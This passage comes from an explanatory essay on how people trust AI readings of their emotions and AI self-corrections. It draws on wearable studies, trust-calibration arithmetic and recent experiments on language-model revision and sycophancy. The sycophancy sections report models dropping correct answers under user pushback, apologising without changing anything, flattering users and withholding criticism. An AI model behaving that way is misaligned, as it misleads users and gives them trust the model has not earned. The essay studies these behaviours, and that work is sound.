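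Hyman read palms when he was young, and he came to believe in palmistry because his clients were so impressed. At a friend's suggestion, he told some of them the opposite of what the lines in their hands were supposed to mean, and they were just as impressed.

A chatbot can do the same thing without anyone having designed it to. Suppose it had written to the nurse, "It sounds like you're carrying a lot tonight." That would have suited her whether she was tired, angry or sad, and she might well have felt understood. If she had then mentioned the twenty hours, the chatbot would have said something apt about exhaustion, and she could have credited it with a reading she had supplied herself. A wrong reading can come to seem right in the same way. After she denied being angry, the chatbot could have suggested that perhaps she had some frustration she hadn't let herself feel, which is nearly always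 true after a night shift.

Starting with vague statements and questions isn't dishonest in itself, since good listeners do it too. The test is whether the system ever makes a claim that goes beyond what the user has told it and that the user could reject. The Barnum effect may also partly explain why participants in the PAIR study felt about equally well understood whether the hidden estimates were close or far off.

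### When the reading changes the feeling

A misreading can disappear in two ways: the machine improves its reading, or the person changes her report of what she feels.

In *Cognitive Effects of False Heart-Rate Feedback*, Stuart Valins (1966) showed male students photographs of women while playing sounds the students believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds were recordings that sped up or slowed down for some of the photographs, and the students found those photographs more attractive. Valins concluded that believing one's heartbeat is changing can affect behaviour, whatever the heart is doing. The experiments in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972) tested that claim with closer attention to the body's actual responses.

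Costa and colleagues brought the idea to wearable devices in 2016 with EmotionCheck, which produces a false heartbeat on the wrist. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier research, that feedback suggesting a lower heart rate during a stressful task helped to reduce people's anxiety. People may have taken the slow pulse for their own and concluded that they must be calm, or the slow rhythm may have been soothing in itself. Manos Tsakiris and colleagues had people wear a device called doppel, which they all believed was measuring their blood pressure, while they waited to give a speech. Those who felt a slow heartbeat-like vibration were less anxious than those whose device was switched off, even though nobody had told them anything about their feelings. The benefit may not depend on a personalised rhythm either. The review *Wearables in ADHD*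 describes an eight-week trial of the same device with 49 young adults, in which vibrations linked to the wearer's heart rate did no better than a fixed pattern.

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) is better evidence, because the experiment varied only the description of the signal. Its 64 participants saw feedback from a skin conductance sensor. For some, the system described the signal as a sign of being "alert and engaged", for others as a sign of being "stressed", and for the rest it gave no interpretation. The framing significantly influenced the emotions people reported. According to Dritsa and Houben, the negative version raised their stress and the positive version lowered it. Participants described strategies for testing the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed it had privileged access to their emotions.

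The same skin conductance signal can support both "stressed" and "alert and engaged", so neither label was strictly a misreading. But both can't have been right for the same person at the same moment, and people judged their feelings to be closer to whichever label they were given. Hollis and colleagues also surveyed 188 people, many of whom expected such systems to measure their emotional experiences objectively. Someone who expects this has some reason to revise her own opinion when the system's reading differs from it.

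This makes errors hard to count. Suppose the nurse would have rated her evening 5 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, but the chatbot tells her she seems to be at 3. If this persuades her that she feels worse than she thought and she reports a 4, the measured error halves even though the system hasn't improved. If the chatbot later takes the reading back, the correction is also harder for her to judge, because she no longer has an unaffected impression of her mood to check it against.

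### People who overrule the machine

Many people do reject readings, and the evidence comes mostly from longer use in everyday life. Dritsa and Houben analysed 200 Amazon reviews of smartwatches that described inaccurate data. They then gave 16 people a Fitbit for three weeks, collected their own reports of sleep, stress and activity by phone, and interviewed them afterwards. Much of the study concerned steps, heart rate and sleep rather than emotion, though some concerned stress.

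Fourteen of the 16 people ignored mismatches because they trusted their own feelings. "The watch is not gonna tell me that I slept well," one said. Another wearer's watch had reported stress so often while she was cycling or walking fast that she had learned to disregard it. The count of 14 probably overstates how firm people are in practice, because some were saying what they would do in scenarios the interviewers described, such as a watch showing high stress while the wearer is calm.

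Their behavior was more mixed. One woman's sleep data had matched her impressions so often that when the two differed, she doubted herself: "Maybe I'm not aware." A man who had woken up satisfied saw a poor score, decided he hadn't slept so well after all, and lost some motivation for the day.

Participants never brought up many of the mismatches. For one participant, the watch recognised 15 activities and missed 10 that she had logged. She mentioned only one of the misses, a walk, because it had annoyed her. Another participant got a sleep score of 85 on two nights that he had rated 4 and 7 out of 7. Eight people had inconsistencies of this kind in their data, but only two recalled any. Three never checked the app. Dritsa and Houben use the term "tension potential" for the difference between the mismatches that exist and those that a person comes across. Most readings inside a chatbot are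 even harder to come across, because there is no app in which to look them up.

The reviews help explain why a false step count is easier to reject than a false mood. In 55% of them, the buyer knew the data couldn't be right, as when a watch counted steps for someone in a wheelchair. In 29%, the buyer had compared the watch with another source, such as a treadmill or a chest strap. Only 10% relied on a conflict between the data and how the buyer felt. A reading of anger is hardly ever impossible in the way those steps were, and users have no device like a chest strap to check it against, so they have to rely on the feeling itself, the kind of evidence the reviewers used least.

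### What decides between acceptance and rejection

Whether a person accepts a wrong reading of her feelings probably depends most on how certain she is of what she feels. In an idealised model, her own impression and the machine's reading are two noisy measurements of the same feeling, with independent errors. If she thinks her own typical error is *s* and the machine's is *m*, the best combined estimate lies a fraction *s*² / (*s*² + *m*²) of the way from her impression to the reading. She should therefore move halfway if she thinks they are equally reliable, but only a tenth of the way if she thinks the machine's typical error is three times hers.

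So deferring to a machine isn't irrational in itself, and someone who is unsure how she feels should defer more. But she has to guess *m*, usually with little evidence. Calling the machine an "intelligent algorithm" encourages a low guess. The E-meter carried no information, so the right adjustment was zero, but its users had no figure for its error and were given a description that made it sound clever. A run of apparent successes also lowers the guess, as it did for the woman who came to trust her sleep data. If those successes were Barnum statements, they should not have changed her guess.

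The same person can therefore reject one reading and accept the next. The nurse was sure that she was tired when she corrected the chatbot. After the row with her sister, she asks it what she is feeling, presumably because she doesn't know, and she is likely to accept any answer that isn't absurd.

The direction of the error also matters, which the formula doesn't capture. In the Fitbit study, seven people described negative feelings that the watch had contradicted, and three described positive ones. Two people who had felt stressed or unsure about their night saw better data than they expected, believed it and felt better. But four felt worse when the watch gave a good score to what they were certain had been a bad night. One man was frustrated to get an 86 after a night of insomnia, although an unexpectedly high score on another occasion had given him more energy. A poor score on a morning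 when he felt refreshed hardly bothered him. With so few people this is only a guess, but people seem to welcome an overly cheerful misreading when they are in doubt and feel insulted by it when they are sure that they feel awful, because it then sounds like a refusal to believe them.

People also accept vague readings, because these don't conflict with what they expect. Howell, Devendorf and colleagues (2018), in *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection*, built Ripple, a shirt with three pinstripes on the sleeve that turn from grey to white when the wearer's skin conductance jumps. They wanted wearers to question the display, so they used a crude algorithm that also responded to sweat from exercise, chose threads that could react to a warm room, and attached no emotion labels. But the seventeen people who wore the shirt over two days rarely questioned whether it reflected their feelings, and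 some became insecure about how much they felt. An earlier study of MoodLight, a lamp that changed colour with two people's skin conductance, had found the same lack of doubt.

Howell and colleagues attribute the shirt's surprising authority partly to the standing of data in our culture. That may well be right, but there is also a simpler possible explanation. A white stripe has no definite meaning, so the wearer has nothing to contradict and supplies the meaning herself. If so, a designer who makes a reading vaguer out of modesty may also make it harder to reject. "You sound angry" was a worse reading of the nurse than the vaguer "you're carrying a lot", but it was specific enough for her to correct.

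### Assistants that were always wrong

In four experiments published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether users learn which systems to doubt once they have enough experience with them. The experiments used 30 questions on physics, probability, general facts and logic, none of them about emotion. Each question had two possible answers, one of which was correct.

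Participants first answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations established the model's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the model might not always be correct.

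The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. Experiments 1 (123 participants) and 2 (128 participants) ended on a question the participant had been very unsure about. Experiment 3 (420 participants, some of whom got one-line hints instead of conversations) ended on the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model's final answer was always wrong.

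| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Model always right before | Model always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

People who found out the correct answers learned to rely less on the bad model, though in the first experiment most of them still accepted its answer after four errors in a row. People who didn't find out relied on both models about equally. (The difference between 38% and 48% isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that they preferred the bad one.) In the second experiment they had some suspicion, rating how often the model had been wrong at 4.0 out of 7 when it always was and 3.0 when it never was. But this hardly affected their choices, so a trust questionnaire would have made them look better calibrated than they were.

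Participants also relied heavily on the model from the start, rather than coming to rely on it with experience. In the fourth experiment, which compared a newer model with human advisors, participants who disagreed with the model in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, versus 50% with a human advisor. Nearly everyone who talked to the model could tell it was an AI.

Participants who were more confident in a right answer were less likely to abandon it. From the pooled data, Jones and colleagues estimate that a participant who was right and 50% confident would switch to the wrong answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for one who was right and 90% confident. Models that flattered people early in the conversation were also more likely to persuade them, but the flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

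How far this applies to feelings depends on whether users can treat their own feelings as the missing feedback. Someone who is sure that she isn't angry knows at once that the reading was wrong, much like a participant who saw the correct answer. Someone who is unsure is more like the participants who never saw it, except that she has no answer key to check later. The experiments suggest that even a long run of misreadings might not change how much she relies on the system. Nobody has run the equivalent study with emotion readings.

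In 4% of conversations, the model itself provided the feedback by abandoning the answer it was supposed to defend, which was nearly always false. In 14 of those 119 cases, the participant had already agreed with that answer. When the participant and the model initially disagreed, the participant ended up with the model's assigned answer 8% of the time if the model backed down and 71% of the time if it didn't. Some of that difference must have other causes, since the model tended to back down on the positions that were hardest to defend and with people who were already resisting.

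## How much trust a correction should earn

After the chatbot apologised for taking tiredness for anger, the nurse had more reason to trust one part of its work and less reason to trust another. Three probabilities separate the parts:

- *a* is the chance that the first reading is right.
- *d* is the chance that a wrong first reading gets put right.
- *f* is the chance that a right first reading gets spoiled, because the system swaps it for a wrong one.

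A final reading can be right because the first one was right and survived, or because the first one was wrong and the system repaired it. Adding the two gives:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that initial accuracy (*a*) is .70, and that the system corrects .40 of its wrong readings (*d*) and spoils .05 of its right ones (*f*). Of 1,000 readings, 700 start out right and 665 of those stay right, while the system corrects 120 of the 300 wrong ones, so final accuracy is .785. If *f* is .191 instead, only 566 of the right readings stay right, and final accuracy is .686, slightly below the initial .70. The system still corrects wrong readings at about twice the rate at which it spoils right ones, but because it starts with more right readings than wrong ones, it spoils 134 and corrects only 120.

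Rearranging the formula shows that reconsidering helps only when *a* is below *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is .89 in the first case and .68 in the second. The more accurate a system's first readings are, the more selective its changes must be for reconsidering to help.

### When a model reconsiders on its own

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates in 29 open-weight models. Each model answered questions about short reading passages, school arithmetic, and whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. It was then given its own answers and told to reconsider them, with no new information. Reconsidering lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on reading, 10 of 28 on arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on causal claims.

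Three of the results show how the rates combine:

| Model | Task | First answers right | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Arithmetic | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reading | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 points |

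The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones (the .191 above), more than three times the larger model's rate. Its accuracy still rose a great deal because it had so few right answers to lose. At the same rates, a starting accuracy of 70% would have fallen to 67%.

Leaving aside changes from one wrong answer to another, about 90% of the small Llama's changes were improvements (381 repairs and 44 spoiled answers), compared with only 43% of the large one's (122 repairs and 159 spoiled answers). Although the large model was usually right, a correction that a user saw it make was more likely to be a change for the worse than an improvement, and the user could not have known this from the correction itself.

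The wording of the instruction mattered too. Zhang tested five versions on 11 models with the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check reduced it the least, while forceful instructions to switch added more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Zhang also trained classifiers to judge from the first answer whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For another model, on causal claims, the classifier left accuracy at 56.1%, while always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, but they suggest that deciding when to revise is a separate skill.

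The study did not include commercial frontier models or questions about feelings. The CAREBench result on models that generated their own account of an event gives some reason to expect a substantial *f* for feelings.

### What a user can count

A user can't observe *a*, *d* or *f* directly, only the errors she notices. In another invented example, 70 of the system's 100 first readings are right. She notices 12 of the 30 errors, and the system repairs all 12 without making any correct reading wrong. First-reading accuracy is 70% and final accuracy is 82%. If she counts only the errors she noticed, she will think 88 of the first readings were right, and if she also counts each repair as a success, she will think all 100 ended up right.

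She missed 18 errors, so both her counts are 18 too high. She counts 88 correct first readings when the true number is 70, and 100 correct readings after corrections when the true number is 82. If she takes the perfect score as a measure of first readings, she is off by 30. This can happen even if she isn't gullible, because she correctly counted everything she saw.

If she had noticed only six errors, final accuracy would have dropped to 76%, while her count of good first readings would have risen to 94. The fewer errors she notices, the better the system looks to her, even though its final accuracy is lower. This is probably common, since people often accept wrong readings of their feelings.

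### One error and one repair

The nurse has seen far fewer than 100 readings. How much should a single error, followed by a single repair, change her mind?

Statisticians often represent a belief about a success rate as a Beta distribution, written with two numbers. Beta(8,2) is roughly the belief of someone who has seen eight successes and two failures. Its average is 8/(8 + 2), so she expects the next attempt to succeed with probability .80. Each new success adds one to the first number, and each new failure adds one to the second. Bigger numbers represent a firmer belief. Beta(80,20) also averages .80, but one more failure would hardly change that average. Beta(1,1) averages .50 and suits someone who has almost no idea what the success rate is, since it treats every rate as equally likely.

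Suppose the nurse's belief about first readings is Beta(8,2) and her belief about repairs is Beta(1,1). The misreading changes the first to Beta(8,3), which has a mean of .727, and the repair changes the second to Beta(2,1), which has a mean of .667. If the two rates are independent and the system never changes a correct reading to a wrong one, the final accuracy she should expect rises from .80 + .20 × .50 = .900 to .727 + .273 × .667 = .909.

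So she can reasonably trust the final result a little more after watching the system fail. The table extends the example to someone who sees several errors in a row, all of them corrected.

| Errors seen and repaired | Expected accuracy of first reading | Expected chance of repair | Expected final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .80 | .50 | .900 |
| 1 | .73 | .67 | .909 |
| 2 | .67 | .75 | .917 |
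| 3 | .62 | .80 | .923 |

By the third error, how much she should trust the final reading has become very different from how much she should trust the first. Someone who thinks only of "the chatbot" will find it hard to keep track of both levels of trust.

The gain is fragile because it depends on her knowing so little about repairs beforehand that one success taught her a lot. If she had already seen the equivalent of four successful and four failed repairs (a Beta(4,4) prior), another success would have raised her estimate only from .50 to .56, and her expected final accuracy would have fallen from .900 to .879.

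The final figure also holds only if the repair process gets a chance to work. After the row with her sister, the nurse probably won't object to a wrong answer. Unless the chatbot can catch the error on its own, the relevant figure that evening is therefore .73, which is lower than before the misreading.

### When trust counts as inflated

To test for overtrust, researchers can compare the accuracy a user expects with the accuracy she will get, separately for first and final readings. In the example with 100 readings, a user who expects 82% of final readings to be right is correct, but one who expects the same of first readings overestimates their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

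That comparison requires knowing the system's real accuracy, but a second test needs only the user's beliefs before and after a correction. After the correction, she may reasonably expect final readings to be more accurate than she did before, as in the table. She should normally expect first readings to be less accurate, because she has just seen one go wrong. If she expects them to be more accurate, the correction has probably raised her trust more than it should have.

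The exception is when the user takes the correction as encouraging evidence about the system's process. The repair rate and the accuracy of first readings are then no longer independent, so a good repair is also weak evidence that first readings are accurate. But to raise trust in first readings overall, that evidence would have to outweigh the error, and an apology is unlikely to be strong enough.

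The two tests can give different results. Someone who expected 50% of first readings to be right, and expects 65% after seeing an error, has moved in the wrong direction on that evidence. If the true figure is 70%, her new estimate is also closer to the truth, though her trust is still too low. Higher trust after a correction is therefore not enough to show that trust is inflated. To test for that, researchers would need to ask participants about first and final readings separately and compare the answers with the system's record.

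Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, show why the level of trust matters. Doctors diagnosed 30 cases with advice from a simulated AI assistant, and after each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Too little trust also led to mistakes, so designers can't solve the problem just by making users suspicious. A single trust rating is enough to predict reliance on an assistant that gives one piece of advice per case. For a chatbot that misreads a user's emotion and then corrects itself, a single rating would combine trust in its readings with trust in its corrections, which ought to move in opposite directions.

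### What an accepted objection proves

For a prompted correction, *d* is the chance that the user notices the error multiplied by the chance that the system then repairs it. In the example with 100 readings, the user had a .40 chance of noticing an error and the system repaired every error the user noticed, so *d* was .40, although the system detected no errors itself.

The nurse could be talking to either of two imaginary chatbots, and she thinks each equally likely. The first accepts every objection. The second weighs each objection against the evidence, and accepts 95% of justified objections and 20% of unjustified ones. If she makes a justified objection and the chatbot accepts it, the probability that she is talking to the second falls from .50 to .49, because the first was slightly more likely to accept. She would learn much more from making an unjustified objection, because only the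 second chatbot ever rejects one.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, apply the same reasoning to language models that have to decide how far to rely on imperfect partners. They point out that a partner's success with guidance is limited evidence of what it can do alone. In some of their 324 scenarios, the model must decide how much to rely on a partner after that guidance has ended. The nurse faces the same decision when she returns with a question she can't answer herself.

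Feelings complicate the matter because the user's word is usually the best evidence available. *BASIL* (2025) notes that, in general, what a user adds when challenging a model may be valid evidence, so a changed answer can be a rational update. A chatbot that disputed whether the nurse was tired would be worse than one that believed her. The chatbot was therefore right to give way, and doing so does show that it can use what she tells it.

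### How readily models give way

Researchers call excessive deference to users sycophancy, and they have studied it mostly with questions that have a known answer. In a 2023 experiment described in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. But Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that such counts don't distinguish self-correction from giving in to the user, and newer studies try to separate the two.

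In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small models that their answer seemed wrong and asked if they were sure, without giving a reason. With room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, raising its accuracy from 66.0% to 71.7%. When replies were cut off at 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. Simple pushback did more harm than good in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), where two models abandoned 49.7% and 37.8% of their right answers.

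Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "I apologize". Its rates imply that only about a quarter of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so most of its concessions came without such a change.

Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models by replaying conversations with and without one line of pushback. On arithmetic problems, two Anthropic models changed their answers for very different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the sum. It wrote out its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. It was 51 or 65 percentage points more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one, depending on the wording. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to drop a right answer than a wrong one. If it showed no working under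 pressure, it changed its answer 98% of the time. A user couldn't have told the two models apart just by seeing either one accept a single justified objection.

Models were also swayed much more by disagreement when the answer was unclear. Huang and Zhang asked models about 240 moral vignettes and compared those where a model's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly with those where it always gave the same answer. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on the first kind, though it didn't sway Claude Opus 5 on either. A nine-word message from a tired nurse is presumably unclear too, so most of these models would have put up little resistance to her objection even if she had been wrong.

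Making a model reject every correction would not solve the problem. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a claim about the answer to factual questions. In half of the cases the model had been right and the claim was false, and in the other half the reverse. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus resisted most users' claims, but it also rejected most of the well-supported corrections. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy lowered deference to both users and good sources. The nurse is the good source on her own mood, so a chatbot made less sycophantic might become slower to believe her.

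For questions closer to feelings, the evidence is older and weaker. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, the strongest being GPT-4o, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models followed helpful hints more often than misleading ones (40.2% against 31.8%). On moral questions, they followed both almost equally (36.8% against 37.1%). At those rates, a system that is right more than half the time loses accuracy by following such hints. However, the models' unprompted moral answers matched the benchmark only about half the time, so they may have had no stable answers to begin with, or the benchmark may be a poor guide to what is right.

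Oram, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of emotion readings in *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts*. They gave three older models conversations between a person seeking help and a supporter, along with an exaggerated or watered-down description of what the person felt. Then they asked whether the person felt that way, either neutrally or with a lead-in such as "Looks like" or "Clearly". The more firmly the question presupposed the false description, the less often the models disagreed with it. They disagreed least often with the watered-down versions, which may be partly fair, since someone who is desperate is also, in a sense, worried. The descriptions concerned a third person, so the test doesn't show what a model does when users contradict its reading of them. Nobody seems to have measured *d* and *f* for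 that case.

A system's reading of a user's emotions may also affect how easily it gives way to the user. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge people's behaviour in real accounts of personal conflicts, first as a stranger's story and then as the user's own. The models withheld between 27.7% and 46.3% of their criticisms when the story was the user's own. Most withheld more if they were also told about the user's recent mood, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models were judging conduct, and they were told the mood instead of inferring it. But a chatbot that mistook the nurse's tiredness for distress might be quicker to agree with whatever she said next because of that mistake.

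## What experiments on visible self-correction have found

To test for inflated trust, an experiment would have to compare how accurate people expect a system to be with how accurate it is. The experiments on visible self-correction have instead measured general impressions, such as whether a chatbot seemed trustworthy, and nearly all of them concern wrong facts, typing errors or failed tasks. How much they reveal about inflated trust depends mainly on what they compared the correction with.

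### A chatbot that was wrong about spinach

For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people online to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed to be friendly and curious about them. Drew asked how their day was going and what they liked to eat, and mentioned that its own favourite cuisine was Italian. It then turned to health and stated one of two common misconceptions, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed the statement, and Drew went back to small talk.

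The correction came last, from a source chosen at random. In one group, Drew itself returned to the statement, whether or not anyone had objected, then asked for the participant's reasoning and challenged it with evidence. In another, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry did this, and the third group got the correction from a webpage. Participants then rated Drew. The figures in the table are on seven-point scales.

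| Source of the correction | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections worked about equally well on the false belief, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. But people rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on both ratings if it had corrected itself. That is a medium-sized effect by the standards of psychology, and it would rarely arise by chance.

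Participants' comments help explain the difference. One wrote that Drew checking its own statements "makes him appear more honest", and another that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". Several treated the false statement as an honest mistake, and one said that "misinformation on a small scale makes the bot feel more real". In the other two groups, the same false statement did more damage. One person who had heard from Dr. Kerry decided Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

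The researchers had scripted both the error and the correction, so Drew had not checked anything or updated any sources. Participants couldn't have known this, and they inferred a capacity to learn from the scripted behaviour. One of them wrote, "Knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew", and added that this led to more trust in Drew's statements. If the participant meant new statements that nobody had yet checked, this is the reaction that the test for inflated trust is meant to detect, because the only new statement known to have been checked was false. A single remark can't establish how common the reaction was. Sen and Lee asked an open-ended question about how far people would trust Drew's information in future, but the rating scales didn't separate new statements from corrected ones.

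### Did rapport make the correction work?

Sen and Lee also measured how much people felt they had disclosed. When Drew corrected itself, people who reported disclosing more tended to change their minds more about the false statement, with a correlation of 0.38. When Dr. Kerry or the webpage gave the correction, the correlation was close to zero. Sen and Lee conclude that rapport makes a correction more effective, but only if the correction comes from the chatbot that built the rapport. They advise designers to treat small talk as groundwork for later corrections.

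The influence could also run the other way. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the correction, so those Drew had just persuaded may have remembered the earlier chat as more personal than it was. This would explain why the link appeared only when Drew did the persuading.

The paper also reports that four measures of the relationship explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change in Drew's group. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.38. The published test statistic is consistent with a regression with no constant term, which measures variation from zero instead of from the average. Measured this way, predicting the same average change for everyone would already explain about 75% of the variation. If the paper used such a regression, the four measures explain only about 30% of the differences between people, in a group of about 33.

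### What Drew would have earned anyway

Sen and Lee's experiment can't support their claim that self-correction was the only strategy that left Drew's credibility undamaged, because nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error and Drew made an error in every group. Without the error, Drew might have scored 6.2, which would mean that all three groups lost trust and the self-correction group lost the least. Drew might also have scored 5.2, which would mean that the correction raised trust above its starting point. Sen and Lee acknowledge that some people in the self-correction group did not fully regain their trust.

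A group that never heard the correction would have been just as informative. Belief fell by nearly three points on average, so many participants must have found the false statement fairly convincing, and most would probably not have noticed the error without the correction. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the right answers relied about as much on an assistant that was always wrong as on one that was always right. Drew might therefore have received the highest rating of all if it had not corrected itself. If so, visible correction would reduce trust in a chatbot while leaving its users better informed, which would give companies a reason to avoid it.

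The comparison between the groups is also uneven, because in the self-correction group Drew finished by arguing a point well, with evidence, while in the other groups someone else did that. Dr. Kerry, who had a doctor's title and had made no error, scored 5.59 for expertise after giving the same kind of correction, almost exactly what Drew scored for correcting itself. So people may have been giving credit for a competent explanation, regardless of who gave it or whether they had made an error earlier.

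Some of the extra trust in the self-correcting Drew was also reasonable. People who saw Drew correct itself had a reason to expect it to fix later errors, and so to trust its final answers more, while people who heard from Dr. Kerry knew only that Drew had left an error uncorrected. The 0.8-point gap therefore doesn't measure excess trust, and there is no accuracy figure to compare with the ratings, because nobody knows how often Drew would have been right about health in general.

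The evidence comes from one session and one error per person. The test statistics fit about 102 participants rather than the reported 120, and the main text doesn't explain what happened to the other 18.

### Corrected typing errors

Comparisons with error-free agents are available for a much smaller kind of mistake, the typo. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied customer service agents who misspelled a word and corrected it in the next message. Most people expect this to put customers off. In a pilot survey of 403 people, only 18% could think of a situation where typing errors might be beneficial.

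In Study 1A, 385 people chatted with "Angela", a simple scripted program introduced as a research agent. For half of them, Angela typed "helo", corrected it to "*help", and later made and corrected another error. These participants rated Angela as more human than those who saw no errors did (3.99 versus 3.27 out of 7). All participants were also asked whether the agent could help them solve a problem and whether it could understand them. The average of those two answers, which the researchers call helpfulness, was 4.91 with the errors and 4.70 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

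Study 2 added an agent that left its errors uncorrected. It scored 3.50 for humanness, about the same as the faultless agent's 3.45, while the agent that corrected itself scored 4.07. Errors therefore made the agent seem more human only when it corrected them. However, 38% of the people who saw the uncorrected errors couldn't say afterwards what they were, compared with 15% of those who saw them corrected. A correction also draws attention to an error that the user might have missed.

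In two other studies, participants did expect an agent to be more helpful if it corrected a typing error. In Study 1C, expected helpfulness was 5.12 for an agent that corrected "esle" to "else" and 4.02 for one that spelled the word correctly from the start. In Study 3, the ratings were 4.59 and 4.10. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that Study 1A found no such gain because Angela was asking personal questions instead of solving a problem. It may matter as much that participants in Studies 1C and 3 saw only an agent's opening messages, while those in Study 1A judged a whole conversation. A corrected typing error may affect people's expectations most when they have almost no other information about the agent.

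These effects could have arisen because people thought they were talking to a person. Study 3 tested this by telling some of the 386 participants that the agent was a chatbot and others that it was a human employee, and not telling the rest which it was. The table shows how human the agent seemed.

| What participants knew | No error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 |
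| Agent's identity not stated | 3.14 | 4.97 |
| Agent is a human | 3.78 | 5.30 |

The effect shrank by more than half when people knew the agent was a chatbot, but it didn't disappear. The gain in expected helpfulness showed no sign of depending on the agent's identity, although with only about 64 people in each version, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

This is better evidence of unearned credit than anything in the Drew experiment. The agents in Study 3 were identical apart from one misspelled word, and mistyping "else" has no bearing on whether an agent can sort out a phone bill. The inference made some sense for people who didn't know whether Angela was a human or a chatbot, because a typing error is decent evidence that an agent is human, and a human may well be more helpful. That reasoning doesn't apply to a known chatbot, because a program doesn't mistype and somebody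 must have added the error on purpose.

But expected helpfulness is not the same as trust, and nobody in these studies relied on Angela for anything. The errors were also trivial. Bluvstein and colleagues note that participants didn't seem to treat them as a sign of general incompetence, and leave open how people would react if the chatbot gave wrong information or if they wanted therapy from it. A chatbot that mistakes the nurse's tiredness for anger, however, has failed at the task she might later trust it to do.

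### When the error gets in the way

The results look different when an error has consequences for the user. Cuadra, Li and colleagues (2021), in *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, had 101 students ask an Amazon Alexa speaker for directions, a text message, a reminder and relaxing music. For some students, Alexa made mistakes, such as starting directions to the Johnson Graduate School of Management instead of the house of a friend called Denice Johnson. It then either detected a problem and asked what it had done wrong, or carried on. The researchers predicted that students would prefer an assistant that repaired its mistakes to one that made none.

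Students instead felt more successful, more efficient and less frustrated with the faultless Alexa than with the self-correcting one, by 1.4 standard deviations, which is a very large difference. They rated the self-correcting Alexa 2.3 standard deviations better than the uncorrected one. The second figure probably overstates the benefit of self-correction, because when students repeated what they had wanted, the uncorrected Alexa answered, "Sorry, I didn't get that," a reply most people would dislike.

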